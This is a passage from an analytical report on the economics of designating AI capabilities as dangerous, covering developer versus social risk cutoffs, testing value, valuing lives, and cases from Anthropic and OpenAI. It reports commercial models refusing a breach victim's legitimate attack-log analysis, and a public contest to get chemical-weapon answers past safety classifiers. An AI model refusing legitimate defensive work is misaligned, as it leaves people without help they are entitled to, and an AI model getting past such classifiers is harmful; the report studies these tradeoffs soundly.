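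The planner and the developer would both release a system when the expected harm is low and withdraw it when the expected harm is high. At intermediate levels, only the developer would release it. With χ equal to 1, the developer tolerates *N* + 1 times as much expected harm as the planner, a factor of about 100 million in a country with 100 million households. This is far more than 25 because an unregulated developer in this model doesn't face reputational damage or lawsuits. The choice between releasing and withdrawing a system is also blunter than a designation that triggers safeguards.

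Guerreiro and colleagues add that the developer may also be more optimistic than society about the harm. It may also assign the capability a lower probability than society does. Suppose the planner's odds on the capability are three times the developer's. If the developer designates when its own odds reach 1 to 2, the planner's odds are by then 3 to 2, or 60%. The effects of optimism and a small share of the harm multiply, so even a somewhat optimistic developer can have a cutoff that outsiders find implausibly high.

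The same kind of gap appears in models of technology adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies whole industries that adopt a risky technology and finds that adoption is inefficient when firms don't count all the damage to society. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) studies companies that use AI in their own operations. A more capable system makes a company more productive, but it also makes a break-in more damaging if the company gives it broad access to data and has weak controls. When the possible losses are large enough, the company does best by using a better system less widely. If the losses of outsiders, such as people whose data leak, are also counted, society would want the company to limit its use of AI in more cases.

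### What gives a developer a stake in the harm

The results of these calculations depend heavily on *b*, which can vary. A developer's most dependable stake in preventing harm comes from its customers, as long as they are the ones who get hurt. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from accidents that harm third parties. Buyers who expect a product to hurt them will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even if no court intervenes. For example, a company that stopped its AI models from making things up would win business from its rivals.

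This works even if the developer never pays for an accident directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency takes the blame. The supplier still has a reason to train a safer model, because the agencies will pay more for it. But the supplier has to bargain over the price and receives only part of the gain, so it may still invest too little. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes, and the mechanism wouldn't carry over to them easily, because most people who would die in an epidemic don't negotiate a price with the developer.

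Reputation can account for some harms that prices miss, since customers may abandon a company that has hurt strangers. It works less well when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). If there is only a 50% chance that anyone traces a disaster to the right company, the reputational part of *b* halves. Competitors also take some of the blame, which gives a developer less reason to avoid an accident. Trout compares a major AI accident to Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, which hurt the whole nuclear industry's reputation.

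A disaster can cost the company itself at most everything it is worth, including its future profits. In the running example, *b* = 2% means the developer would lose $20 billion in the $1 trillion catastrophe. Many frontier developers are worth more than that. Trout reports that investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in 2025. If the catastrophe wiped out a company worth that much, *b* would be 30% and the private cutoff would be 3.2%, close to the social cutoff.

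This is probably the best argument that developers' interests already roughly match society's. It has some force for a disaster of that size, but it gets weaker as disasters get bigger. In a $100 trillion catastrophe the company still loses $300 billion, so the private cutoff stays at 3.2% while the social cutoff falls to 0.02%. The law may not make a company pay even this much, and its assets limit what a court can collect. The argument also depends on the company being destroyed. If it expected to lose a tenth of its value, its cutoff for the $1 trillion catastrophe would be 25%.

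Harm to the developer's own staff adds little to *b*. A company with 8,000 employees employs about one-millionth of the world's population. If everyone were equally exposed and the employees' safety were the developer's only stake, *b* would be 0.0001% and the private cutoff would be above 99.9%. Employees can have more influence than this suggests, because they can refuse to work on a model or resign in public, but they do so mostly out of concern for other people, which is a different kind of stake.

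A developer's concern for other people's losses can move its cutoff a great deal. Suppose the developer counts each dollar of those losses as a fraction *w* of a dollar of its own. Its effective loss share then rises from *a* to *a* + *w*(1 − *a*), and its effective harm share rises from *b* to *b* + *w*(1 − *b*).

| Weight on other people's losses (*w*) | Effective *a*/*b* | Private cutoff |
|---|---|---|
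| 0 | 25 | 33% |
| 1% | 17 | 25% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 8.5% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.9% |

If this developer cares about strangers a tenth as much as about itself, its cutoff falls from 33% to 8.5%, and it would then designate the model that has a 10% probability of being dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. This allows a higher *w*, the weight a developer puts on harm to others, but doesn't guarantee one.

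A mission can also push the cutoff up. Trout points out that the heads of several AI companies describe the race to build very powerful AI as something that could decide the fate of humanity. A leader who believes this, and thinks the wrong company might win, will count a delay to their own company as a loss to the world, which raises *L*. The belief may be right, but it is also convenient for a company to hold.

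### When the developer is too cautious

If *a* is smaller than *b*, the developer instead designates too readily. Suppose it bears 1% of the loss from an over-designation and 4% of the harm from a missed capability. Its odds cutoff is then a quarter of the social one, so its probability cutoff is about 0.5%. It will designate a model with a 1% probability of having the capability, which raises the total expected cost to society by about $0.5 billion.

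Gans (2024) notes that economists have usually worried that companies develop and adopt new technology too slowly for society's good. An inventor typically captures only part of an invention's value, so other people bear much of the loss when it goes unused. In the designation decision, this corresponds to a small *a*.

Users bore that kind of loss in July 2026, after an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that the company's response team wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team did the analysis with GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own computers. The providers lost a little business, while the victim lost time during an emergency. This doesn't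 prove that the safeguards were too strict overall. Hugging Face itself recommended that providers keep them and that defenders have a vetted fallback of their own.

A developer may even profit from an over-designation. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release also advertises how powerful it is. According to Commey, controlled access also protects subscription income, keeps users dependent and gives the provider data about what they do. If these gains exceed the developer's share of the costs, *a* is negative and the developer prefers to designate at any probability. This is more plausible when a designation mainly restricts who can use a model than when it also requires expensive security or a pause in training. Commey also describes the opposite incentive, where a company might release a model's weights to establish a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product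 while others bear the harm from misuse.

*b* can also be too large. When a scandal drives customers to a competitor, the developer loses business, but much of that loss is the competitor's gain and so isn't part of *H*. A delay that sends customers elsewhere raises *a* in the same way, and in a race for market share *a* can exceed 100%. If the developer in the running example lost $2 billion of business from an over-designation that cost everyone combined only $1 billion, its *a* would be 200% and its cutoff 67%.

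So competition can distort both sides, and the direction depends on what the company fears more. Trout cites work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who find that a firm takes too little care if it mainly worries about going under for lack of profit, and may take too much if it mainly worries that an accident will ruin it. Trout thinks that AI startups burning through their investors' money mostly have the first worry, because falling behind seems a more immediate danger to them than a catastrophe.

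The same company can be too cautious about some harms and not cautious enough about others. An offensive or embarrassing answer does limited damage, but journalists can trace it to the developer within hours, and users put up with the refusals that prevent such answers, so *b* is large and *a* is small. For a weapon that might kill people years later in another country, *b* is small, and *a* may be large if the safeguards delay the company's next model. People who complain that chatbots refuse too much and people who complain that developers neglect catastrophic risks could therefore both be right.

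In the running example, an over-designation wastes at most $1 billion, while leaving a model undesignated at a probability just under the private cutoff costs about $16 billion in expectation. But if nearly all models have probabilities below 2%, an overcautious developer has many more chances to be wrong, and the small losses add up.

### Which tests are worth paying for

A test is useful only if its result could change a decision, so a developer and a planner with different cutoffs value the same test differently.

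Without more evidence, the developer clears a model with a 10% prior probability of having the capability, while the planner designates it. The developer would change its decision only after a worrying result, and the planner only after a reassuring one. The test from the earlier examples, which flags 80% of capable models and 20% of the rest, changes neither decision. A flag raises the probability to 31%, just short of the developer's 33% cutoff, and a clean result lowers it to 2.7%, which is still too high for the planner to clear the model. At a prior of 1%, the same test is useful only to the planner, because a flag raises the probability to about 4%, which is enough for the planner to designate the model but far below the developer's cutoff. The test is then worth about $200 million if the planner makes the decision and nothing to the developer.

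Better tests widen the disagreement. Bova and colleagues simulate what happens when tests are weak or badly placed. In their model, AI systems become steadily more dangerous, rising one point per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tests are meant to detect when they pass a threshold at 5. One set of tests has four times the detection rate of the other. If both cover the whole scale evenly, the stronger set detects the crossing half a step late on average, and the weaker set one and a half steps late. The weaker set has just under a 10% chance of never detecting it.

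If testers run out of resources and the tests become sparse above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing rises to about 10% for the stronger set and 40% for the weaker one. If the threshold lies in the sparse region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and the model assumes tests never raise a false alarm.

We can use the 10% and 40% miss rates to calculate the value of two tests in the running example. The prior is again 10%, and neither test ever flags a model that lacks the capability.

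| | Weak test (misses 40%) | Strong test (misses 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after a clean result | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Value to the developer | $60 million | $90 million |
| Value to everyone, if the developer decides | $3 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Value to everyone, if the planner decides | $0 | $400 million |

Without a test, the developer clears the model and expects to lose $100 million from a missed capability. The weak test catches 60% of capable models, which saves the developer $60 million, while the strong test saves it $90 million. If the strong test costs $50 million more, the developer will choose the weak one, because upgrading would save it only another $30 million, even though the upgrade would be worth $1.5 billion to everyone combined. The tests' only benefit is preventing missed capabilities, so the developer receives 2% of their total value, the same as its share of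 the harm.

The planner's figures are smaller because the planner would designate the model anyway. Testing helps the planner only by avoiding an unnecessary designation, and only the strong test can bring the probability below the 2% needed for that. Testing is therefore worth most to society when the person who acts on the results has the wrong cutoff. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect extra testing to make up fully for a high cutoff. With the strong test, the expected loss to everyone combined from missed capabilities is still $0.5 billion. With the weak test it is $2 billion, more than twice the cost of designating every such model.

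The developer's cost of testing also differs from society's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company which delays a release for more tests may lose market share to less careful competitors. The company counts the whole loss as a cost, but some of it is only a transfer to those competitors. It therefore tends to overestimate the social cost of testing while counting only a small part of the benefit.

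Bova and colleagues show how this could happen over several generations of models. They assume that competition makes developers invest less in new tests as the rewards for speed grow. At first the existing tests still work, and estimates of danger stay accurate or even improve. Then, just past the danger threshold, the models outgrow the tests and the estimates fall far behind the actual danger. The early accuracy makes this worse because it can convince people that they understand the danger. Catching up is then hard because testers have less time to build good tests and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

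A good test is useless if nobody acts on the result. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to testing, where staff dismiss early warnings as false positives, often under a tight deadline, and then try to justify the dismissal. A developer with a high private cutoff has a reason to do this with every ambiguous result. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish this from honest scepticism about a noisy test.

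Some risks only show up in use, so developers also test by releasing a model to a limited group first. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as an example. In their model, the developer sets the risk cutoff for such trials too high, so over a range of moderate risks it releases the system to everyone when the planner would begin with a sample. When the risk is high enough that both would run a trial, the developer's is too big. Each extra participant brings the developer information and revenue, while most of the harm from a larger trial falls on people outside it.

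## How can mass deaths and catastrophic damage be given a monetary value?

The running example assumes a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and the 2% social cutoff depends on that figure. Much of the cost would be deaths, which have no market price, while companies record the costs of delays and safeguards in dollars. Governments also have to compare deaths with monetary costs when they regulate cars or air pollution, and their economists have a standard method for expressing both in dollars. That method was developed for small risks and fits catastrophes less well for several reasons, some of which raise *H* and some of which lower it.

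### The value of a statistical life

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. Ten thousand people in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call this $10 million, the extra pay divided by the extra risk, the *value of a statistical life*.

Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers compare large numbers of workers and try to separate the effect of risk on pay from the effects of skill, industry and region. Others look at what people pay for safer products, or ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. All these methods have problems. Workers may misjudge how dangerous their jobs are, and those who take dangerous jobs may mind the danger less than other people do. Few survey respondents have a firm view of what avoiding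 a 1 in 100,000 risk is worth to them.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen. The Environmental Protection Agency has used roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*. Britain's transport ministry uses a little over £2 million for a road death, or about $2.7 million, about a fifth of the American transport figure. Lower British incomes explain only part of the difference. The British figure also rests largely on a small survey from the 1990s, while the American one is based on wage data.

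These figures reflect what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, not the price of a known person's life, as Robinson explains in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*. Hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million, and a country will often spend far more than that to rescue one trapped miner. The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction between known and statistical lives in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). A developer deciding whether to declare a capability dangerous is dealing with statistical lives, since nobody can yet say who would die.

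If each death is valued at $10 million, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $1 trillion, the size of the catastrophe in the running example. The safeguards lower the probability of that catastrophe by 5 percentage points, so they save 5,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, the value used for *H*.

### When the risk to each person is large

If 100,000 deaths were spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, each person would face a 1 in 80,000 risk of dying. American workers run a somewhat larger risk at work every year, so a value of life estimated from wages should still apply. Multiplying that value by the number of people alive gives $80,000 trillion for human extinction, or about 700 years of the world's economic output. People couldn't pay that much to prevent it, because they can't spend more on safety than they have.

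A simple model shows where the multiplication starts to fail. Let *V* be the value of a statistical life at small risks, *W* a person's lifetime wealth and *r* the risk of death that a safeguard would remove. Under a common assumption about how the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer (a "relative risk aversion" of 2), the most the person would pay is

*Vr* / (1 + *Vr*/*W*).

With *V* at $10 million and *W* at $3 million (figures chosen for illustration), this gives the following amounts.

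| Risk removed | Simple multiplication | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $97,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $750,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.9 million |
| 100% | $10 million | $2.3 million |

So limited wealth lowers *H*, but only for catastrophes that threaten a large part of the population. Even certain death lowers the value per life only to about a quarter of $10 million. (Charles Jones's model of how much to spend on existential risk from AI starts from the same trade-off between money and survival.)

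Asking what people would pay to avoid a risk also assumes that they should be the ones paying. If they have a right not to have the risk imposed on them, the better question is how much they would have to be paid to accept it, and their wealth doesn't limit that amount. In the same model, a person who would pay $750,000 to remove a 10% risk of death would want about $1.8 million to accept one. Above a risk of 23%, no sum would be enough. Using this measure raises *H*, but only slightly when the risk to each person is tiny.

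### Losses that fall heavily or spread

Money losses also hurt more when they take a bigger share of someone's income, so how concentrated the losses are can matter more than their total. With a relative risk aversion of 2, losing a tenth of one's income counts as 11% more than the dollar amount, losing half as twice the amount, and losing nine tenths as ten times the amount. A $1 trillion loss spread over the whole world is less than 1% of a year's output, so the correction is negligible. If the same loss fell on 20 million people who each earned $60,000 and had no savings or insurance, it would take five sixths of their income for the year and count as $6 trillion. The cutoff would then fall from 2% to about 0.3%.

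A disaster that kills many people also causes other losses. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States while it was still under way. They valued premature deaths at $7 million each, or $4.4 trillion in total, and lost output at $7.6 trillion. Lasting illness and poor mental health made up the rest of the $16 trillion. If the same proportions held in the running example, a disaster with $1 trillion worth of deaths would cost $3.6 trillion in all, and the cutoff would be about 0.55%.

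Even that ratio comes from a country whose hospitals, courts and food supply kept working. A disaster that broke them could kill many more people later and leave the survivors poorer for decades. These later losses can't be estimated well from recent experience, but including them can only raise *H*.

### Why the average may not settle down

*H* averages over possible disasters of different sizes, and the average can depend almost entirely on the very worst ones.

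Suppose a disaster costs at least $100 billion, and the chance of exceeding a given loss falls a hundredfold each time the loss gets ten times bigger. The average loss is then $200 billion. If the chance falls only tenfold, losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion add $230 billion to the average, and so does each later tenfold range. These ranges continue without limit, so the average is infinite. Statisticians call distributions like this *heavy-tailed*. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* that historical death tolls from epidemics have even heavier tails than this, at least until the size of the human population sets a limit.

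The economist Martin Weitzman turned this into a general warning in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His *dismal theorem* concerns a society whose limited data about how bad things can get leave it unsure how widely outcomes vary. Averaging over that uncertainty turns a bell curve into a curve with a heavier tail. If consumption falls by a factor of *e*<sup>*z*</sup>, the value of an extra dollar to the survivors grows exponentially with *z*, while the probability of a fall that large shrinks only like a power of *z*. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected benefit of carrying a little wealth into the disaster is infinite, and society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

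If *H* were infinite, the cutoff for designating a model as dangerous would be zero, and the developer would have to treat every model as dangerous. Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally and set a limit on how bad the outcome could be, based on something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. He warned that the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be heavy enough, and the value of a dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Society must also be unable to learn that things are going badly and change course in time. Nordhaus also pointed out that the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against any remote threat of ruin, such as an asteroid.

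Nordhaus is right that the expected loss from AI is not infinite, because the amount that can be lost is finite. His point about changing course is less reassuring for AI. Although a company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, nobody can recall a pathogen or a stolen copy of a model's weights.

A limit on losses makes the average finite, but the average can still depend heavily on the limit chosen. In the tenfold case above, counting every loss over $100 trillion as exactly $100 trillion gives an average of $790 billion, and raising the limit to $1,000 trillion raises the average only to about $1 trillion. If the chance of exceeding a given loss falls only fivefold with each tenfold increase in size, the same change in the limit roughly doubles the average, from $2.4 trillion to $5 trillion. Heavy tails nearly always raise *H* above an estimate based on a typical disaster, but a short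 record usually lacks the events that would show this.

*L* could also have a heavy tail. If a delayed model would have helped stop a pandemic, the possible losses from over-designation are enormous. Someone who accepted that expected losses were infinite on both sides could not use the rule to decide.

### What pandemics and cyberattacks might cost

Past disasters and insurers' scenarios give a rough idea of the sums involved, but the ranges are broad. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) caution in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only a very broad range.

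The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion of output through 2024. The World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At $10 million each, those deaths come to $149 trillion, about eleven times the lost output, so the total depends mostly on the value placed on a life.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic Risk*, used much lower values because they adjusted for incomes in each part of the world. They estimated that influenza pandemics cause an average of 720,000 deaths a year, with most years far below the average and a few far above it. They put the expected loss at about $500 billion a year, or about $700,000 per death, even with lost income included.

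These are natural pandemics, and a designed one could be worse. OpenAI's higher biological threshold covers models that can help an expert create a dangerous new agent, which OpenAI thinks could kill millions. At $10 million per life, each million deaths adds $10 trillion.

Cyberattacks have done far less damage so far. The White House estimated that NotPetya, Russian malware that spread around the world in 2017, cost $10 billion. Scenarios written for insurers involve much larger losses. *Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, estimates that a hypothetical attack on the power grid of the north-eastern United States would cost from $243 billion to over $1 trillion. In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, attackers disrupt the world's payment systems, causing losses of $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

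### Exchange rates in official definitions

Developers and legislators rarely put a price on a life, but some of their definitions of catastrophe include both a number of casualties and a sum of money. Dividing the sum by the number of casualties gives a monetary value per casualty.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Treating these two thresholds as equivalent gives roughly $100 million per casualty. The wording allows values from $22 million ($200 billion for 9,000 people) to $450 million ($900 billion for 2,000 people), but even the lowest exceeds the American transport figure.

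California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses smaller numbers. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Dividing the damage threshold by the casualty threshold gives $20 million per casualty. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the same definition for New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

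| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Implied rate per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | $20 million |
| The RAISE Act before amendment | 100 or more | $1 billion | $10 million |

The last row is a reason to be wary of these rates. The RAISE Act as first passed set its limit at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly records that an earlier draft of California's bill also used 100 people. When each state lowered the number to 50, the implied value of a casualty doubled. New York made the change to match California's law, and there is no sign that its lawmakers had reconsidered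 the value of a life.

OpenAI also uses two rates. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the plan for complying with these laws, defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property losses, so its rate is a fifth of the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because they serve different purposes.

The definitions also don't work as exchange rates. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold in the SB 53 definition, although at $20 million per life it would cost $1.7 billion. The thresholds are used to identify which risks deserve attention. They were probably chosen as round numbers that seemed large enough, and they count a serious injury the same as a death. Still, the rates suggest that people writing about AI catastrophes don't consider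 $10 million per life excessive.

### Should anyone put a price on lives?

Many people think it is wrong to put a monetary value on mass deaths and catastrophic damage. Ackerman and Heinzerling argue in *Priceless* (2004) that life, health and nature lose their meaning when economists convert them into dollars. Philosophers make the related point that lives and money may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can rank them. Joseph Raz describes a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986): if two options were exactly equal in value, a slight improvement to one would make it the better choice. Someone who can't rank a billion-dollar delay against a small chance of mass death will still be unable to rank them if the delay costs a dollar less, so the two options are not equal in value.

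If that is right, there may be no single correct cutoff. Suppose no argument can settle whether a life should be valued at $5 million or $50 million. The cutoff in the running example could then be anywhere from 4% to 0.4%, and people would have to decide on other grounds about any model whose probability fell in that range.

The inequality of these prices is harder to defend. People with less money pay less for safety, so basing values on willingness to pay makes a poor person's death count as a smaller loss. Economists contributing to a 1995 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in rich countries at about fifteen times those in the poorest, and governments of poorer countries protested. Within one country, agencies usually avoid the problem by using one figure for everybody. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission made an exception in 2024, when it gave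 people under 18 twice the adult value, up to about $26 million, but it dropped the change in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A global planner could likewise choose a single value for everyone alive, but that would be a moral decision, because wage data don't provide such a value.

Consent is a further difficulty. Miners get higher wages for dangerous work and can leave, whereas people who might die in an AI-assisted epidemic have not agreed to the risk and are not paid for it. The risks miners accept may therefore be a poor guide to the risks a developer should be allowed to impose on strangers. Some would conclude that nobody should impose more than a certain risk on others, whatever the benefits. Such a rule resembles the limits in aviation and nuclear safety, and following it doesn't require putting a dollar value on deaths.

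Defenders of pricing answer that every cutoff implies a price, even if the committee that set it refused on principle to discuss the value of life. In the running example, if deaths are the only harm, the implied value of a life is $200,000 divided by the cutoff. A 2% cutoff implies $10 million, and a 33% cutoff implies about $600,000. This calculation doesn't prove that anyone consciously made such a trade-off, or that $600,000 is wrong, but it lets outsiders see the value implied by the committee's decision.

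Decisions made without such a check tend to be inconsistent. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) found that some life-saving measures in the United States saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. Moving money from the second group to the first would save more people without spending more.

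In January 2026 the US EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on ozone and fine particles because it considered the estimates too uncertain. It still put a dollar value on the rules' costs. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, insisted that it would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Robinson replies that leaving a benefit out encourages people to treat it as zero. For example, by the EPA's own central estimate, one rule on fine particles would cost about $590 million in 2032 and prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year. Rejecting it would imply a value below $300,000 per life.

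Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) add in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency still estimates what companies will spend, although those costs are uncertain too. An AI developer could easily do the same, because it can estimate the cost of a delayed launch fairly well but can only guess roughly at the harm from a catastrophe. If it counted only what it could measure with confidence, it would set *H* at zero and never designate any capability as dangerous.

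### How far the cutoff moves

The next table varies only the value of a life in the running example. The 100,000 deaths are the only harm included.

| Value per death | Where the figure comes from | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| $0.7 million | Fan, Jamison and Summers, worldwide | 29% |
| $2.7 million | British transport ministry | 7.4% |
| $10 million | Running example | 2.0% |
| $14.2 million | US Department of Transportation | 1.4% |
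| $20 million | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 1.0% |
| $100 million | OpenAI's definition of severe harm | 0.2% |

The choice among national governments' figures changes the cutoff by a factor of about five. The size of the disaster and the chance that the capability leads to one can change the cutoff far more. The columns in the following table show by how many percentage points the safeguards reduce the chance of disaster when the capability is present. "Never" means the safeguards cost more than the harm they would prevent, even if the capability were certain to be present.

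| Total loss in the disaster | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (NotPetya) | Never | Never | Never |
| $243 billion (grid attack, low estimate) | Never | 41% | 8.2% |
| $1 trillion (running example) | 100% | 10% | 2.0% |
| $3.5 trillion (payments attack, main estimate) | 29% | 2.9% | 0.57% |
| $16 trillion (COVID-19 in the United States) | 6.3% | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| $149 trillion (COVID-19 deaths worldwide at $10 million each) | 0.67% | 0.07% | 0.01% |

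Designation is justified in every column of the last two rows for a model with a 10% probability of having the capability. For a grid attack at the low estimate, designation makes sense only if the safeguards reduce the chance of disaster by more than about 4 percentage points, and a developer would struggle to show that they do.

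## What have developers done when they could not rule a capability out?

In the running example, the developer's private cutoff is about 33% and the social cutoff is 2%. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their cutoffs, but both have described decisions they made when they were unsure whether a model had a dangerous capability, and these decisions give some idea of what the cutoffs are.

A developer that designates a model as dangerous at a probability of 20% has a cutoff of at most 20%, while one that clears a model at 20% has a cutoff of at least 20%. Estimating the cutoff therefore requires both kinds of decision, along with some idea of the probability in each case.

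### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, although it hadn't determined that the model had reached the threshold requiring them. That threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and was a forerunner of today's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks that stand in for steps in making such weapons. Some outside testers found it "qualitatively different" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still evaluating the model at launch, because models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold.

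Anthropic explained at the launch that, under its policy at the time, a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached the threshold or if the company hadn't yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic could show this for Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, but not for Opus 4.

The protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them at a low speed would take a long time.

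Anthropic reported that the classifiers added only "moderate" computing costs, without giving a figure, and it expected false alarms to affect a narrow range of requests. In February 2026 it described the overall cost to the company as reasonable. But according to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, has stressed how much effort the work took.

Some evidence suggested that the protections would work, which also matters because effective safeguards lower the cutoff. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. The classifiers that Anthropic deployed were smaller, so they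 may have been easier to beat.

Anthropic also wanted practice using its safeguards. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the model turned out to need it, partly to start finding and fixing problems with the safeguards. This practice is useful even if the capability is absent, so it reduces *L*, the loss from an over-designation. A company with this motive would designate at a lower probability without being any more concerned about strangers.

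It may never become clear whether Opus 4 had the capability. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models now pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge. It said this prevents it from making a strong case that the risk is low, but isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Without a clear answer, nobody can check whether the company's estimate of the probability was accurate.

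### OpenAI's biology designation

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The High threshold covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating biological or chemical threats. In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) had described the safeguards the company was adding as its models grew more capable in the field. BGR reported that its o3 model was still below the High threshold.

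The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praises OpenAI in *Risky Business* for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence of risk, publishing a detailed account of its tests, and using outside testers.

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes OpenAI as needing "near perfection" from its safeguards, with human reviewers ready to catch whatever the automated systems missed. Still, the High designation didn't stop OpenAI from selling the product. Its framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, while only a Critical model also needs them during development. A High designation is therefore less restrictive, since research can carry on much as before.

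OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. In December 2025 it was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg, 2025), and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in that area. A developer that assumes a model will qualify as High can start building safeguards before the test results arrive, so a worrying result causes less delay.

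### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, regardless of what competitors did, if it could not keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level. Its stated reason was that pausing alone would let less careful companies pull ahead. It kept its existing protections, including ASL-3.

The second justification GovAI reports is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. The next table shows how strong this incentive can be in the running example by varying the total cost of an over-designation and keeping the other figures unchanged.

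| Cost of an over-designation (*L*) | Developer's cutoff | Social cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| $100 million | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 33% | 2.0% |
| $5 billion | 71% | 9.1% |

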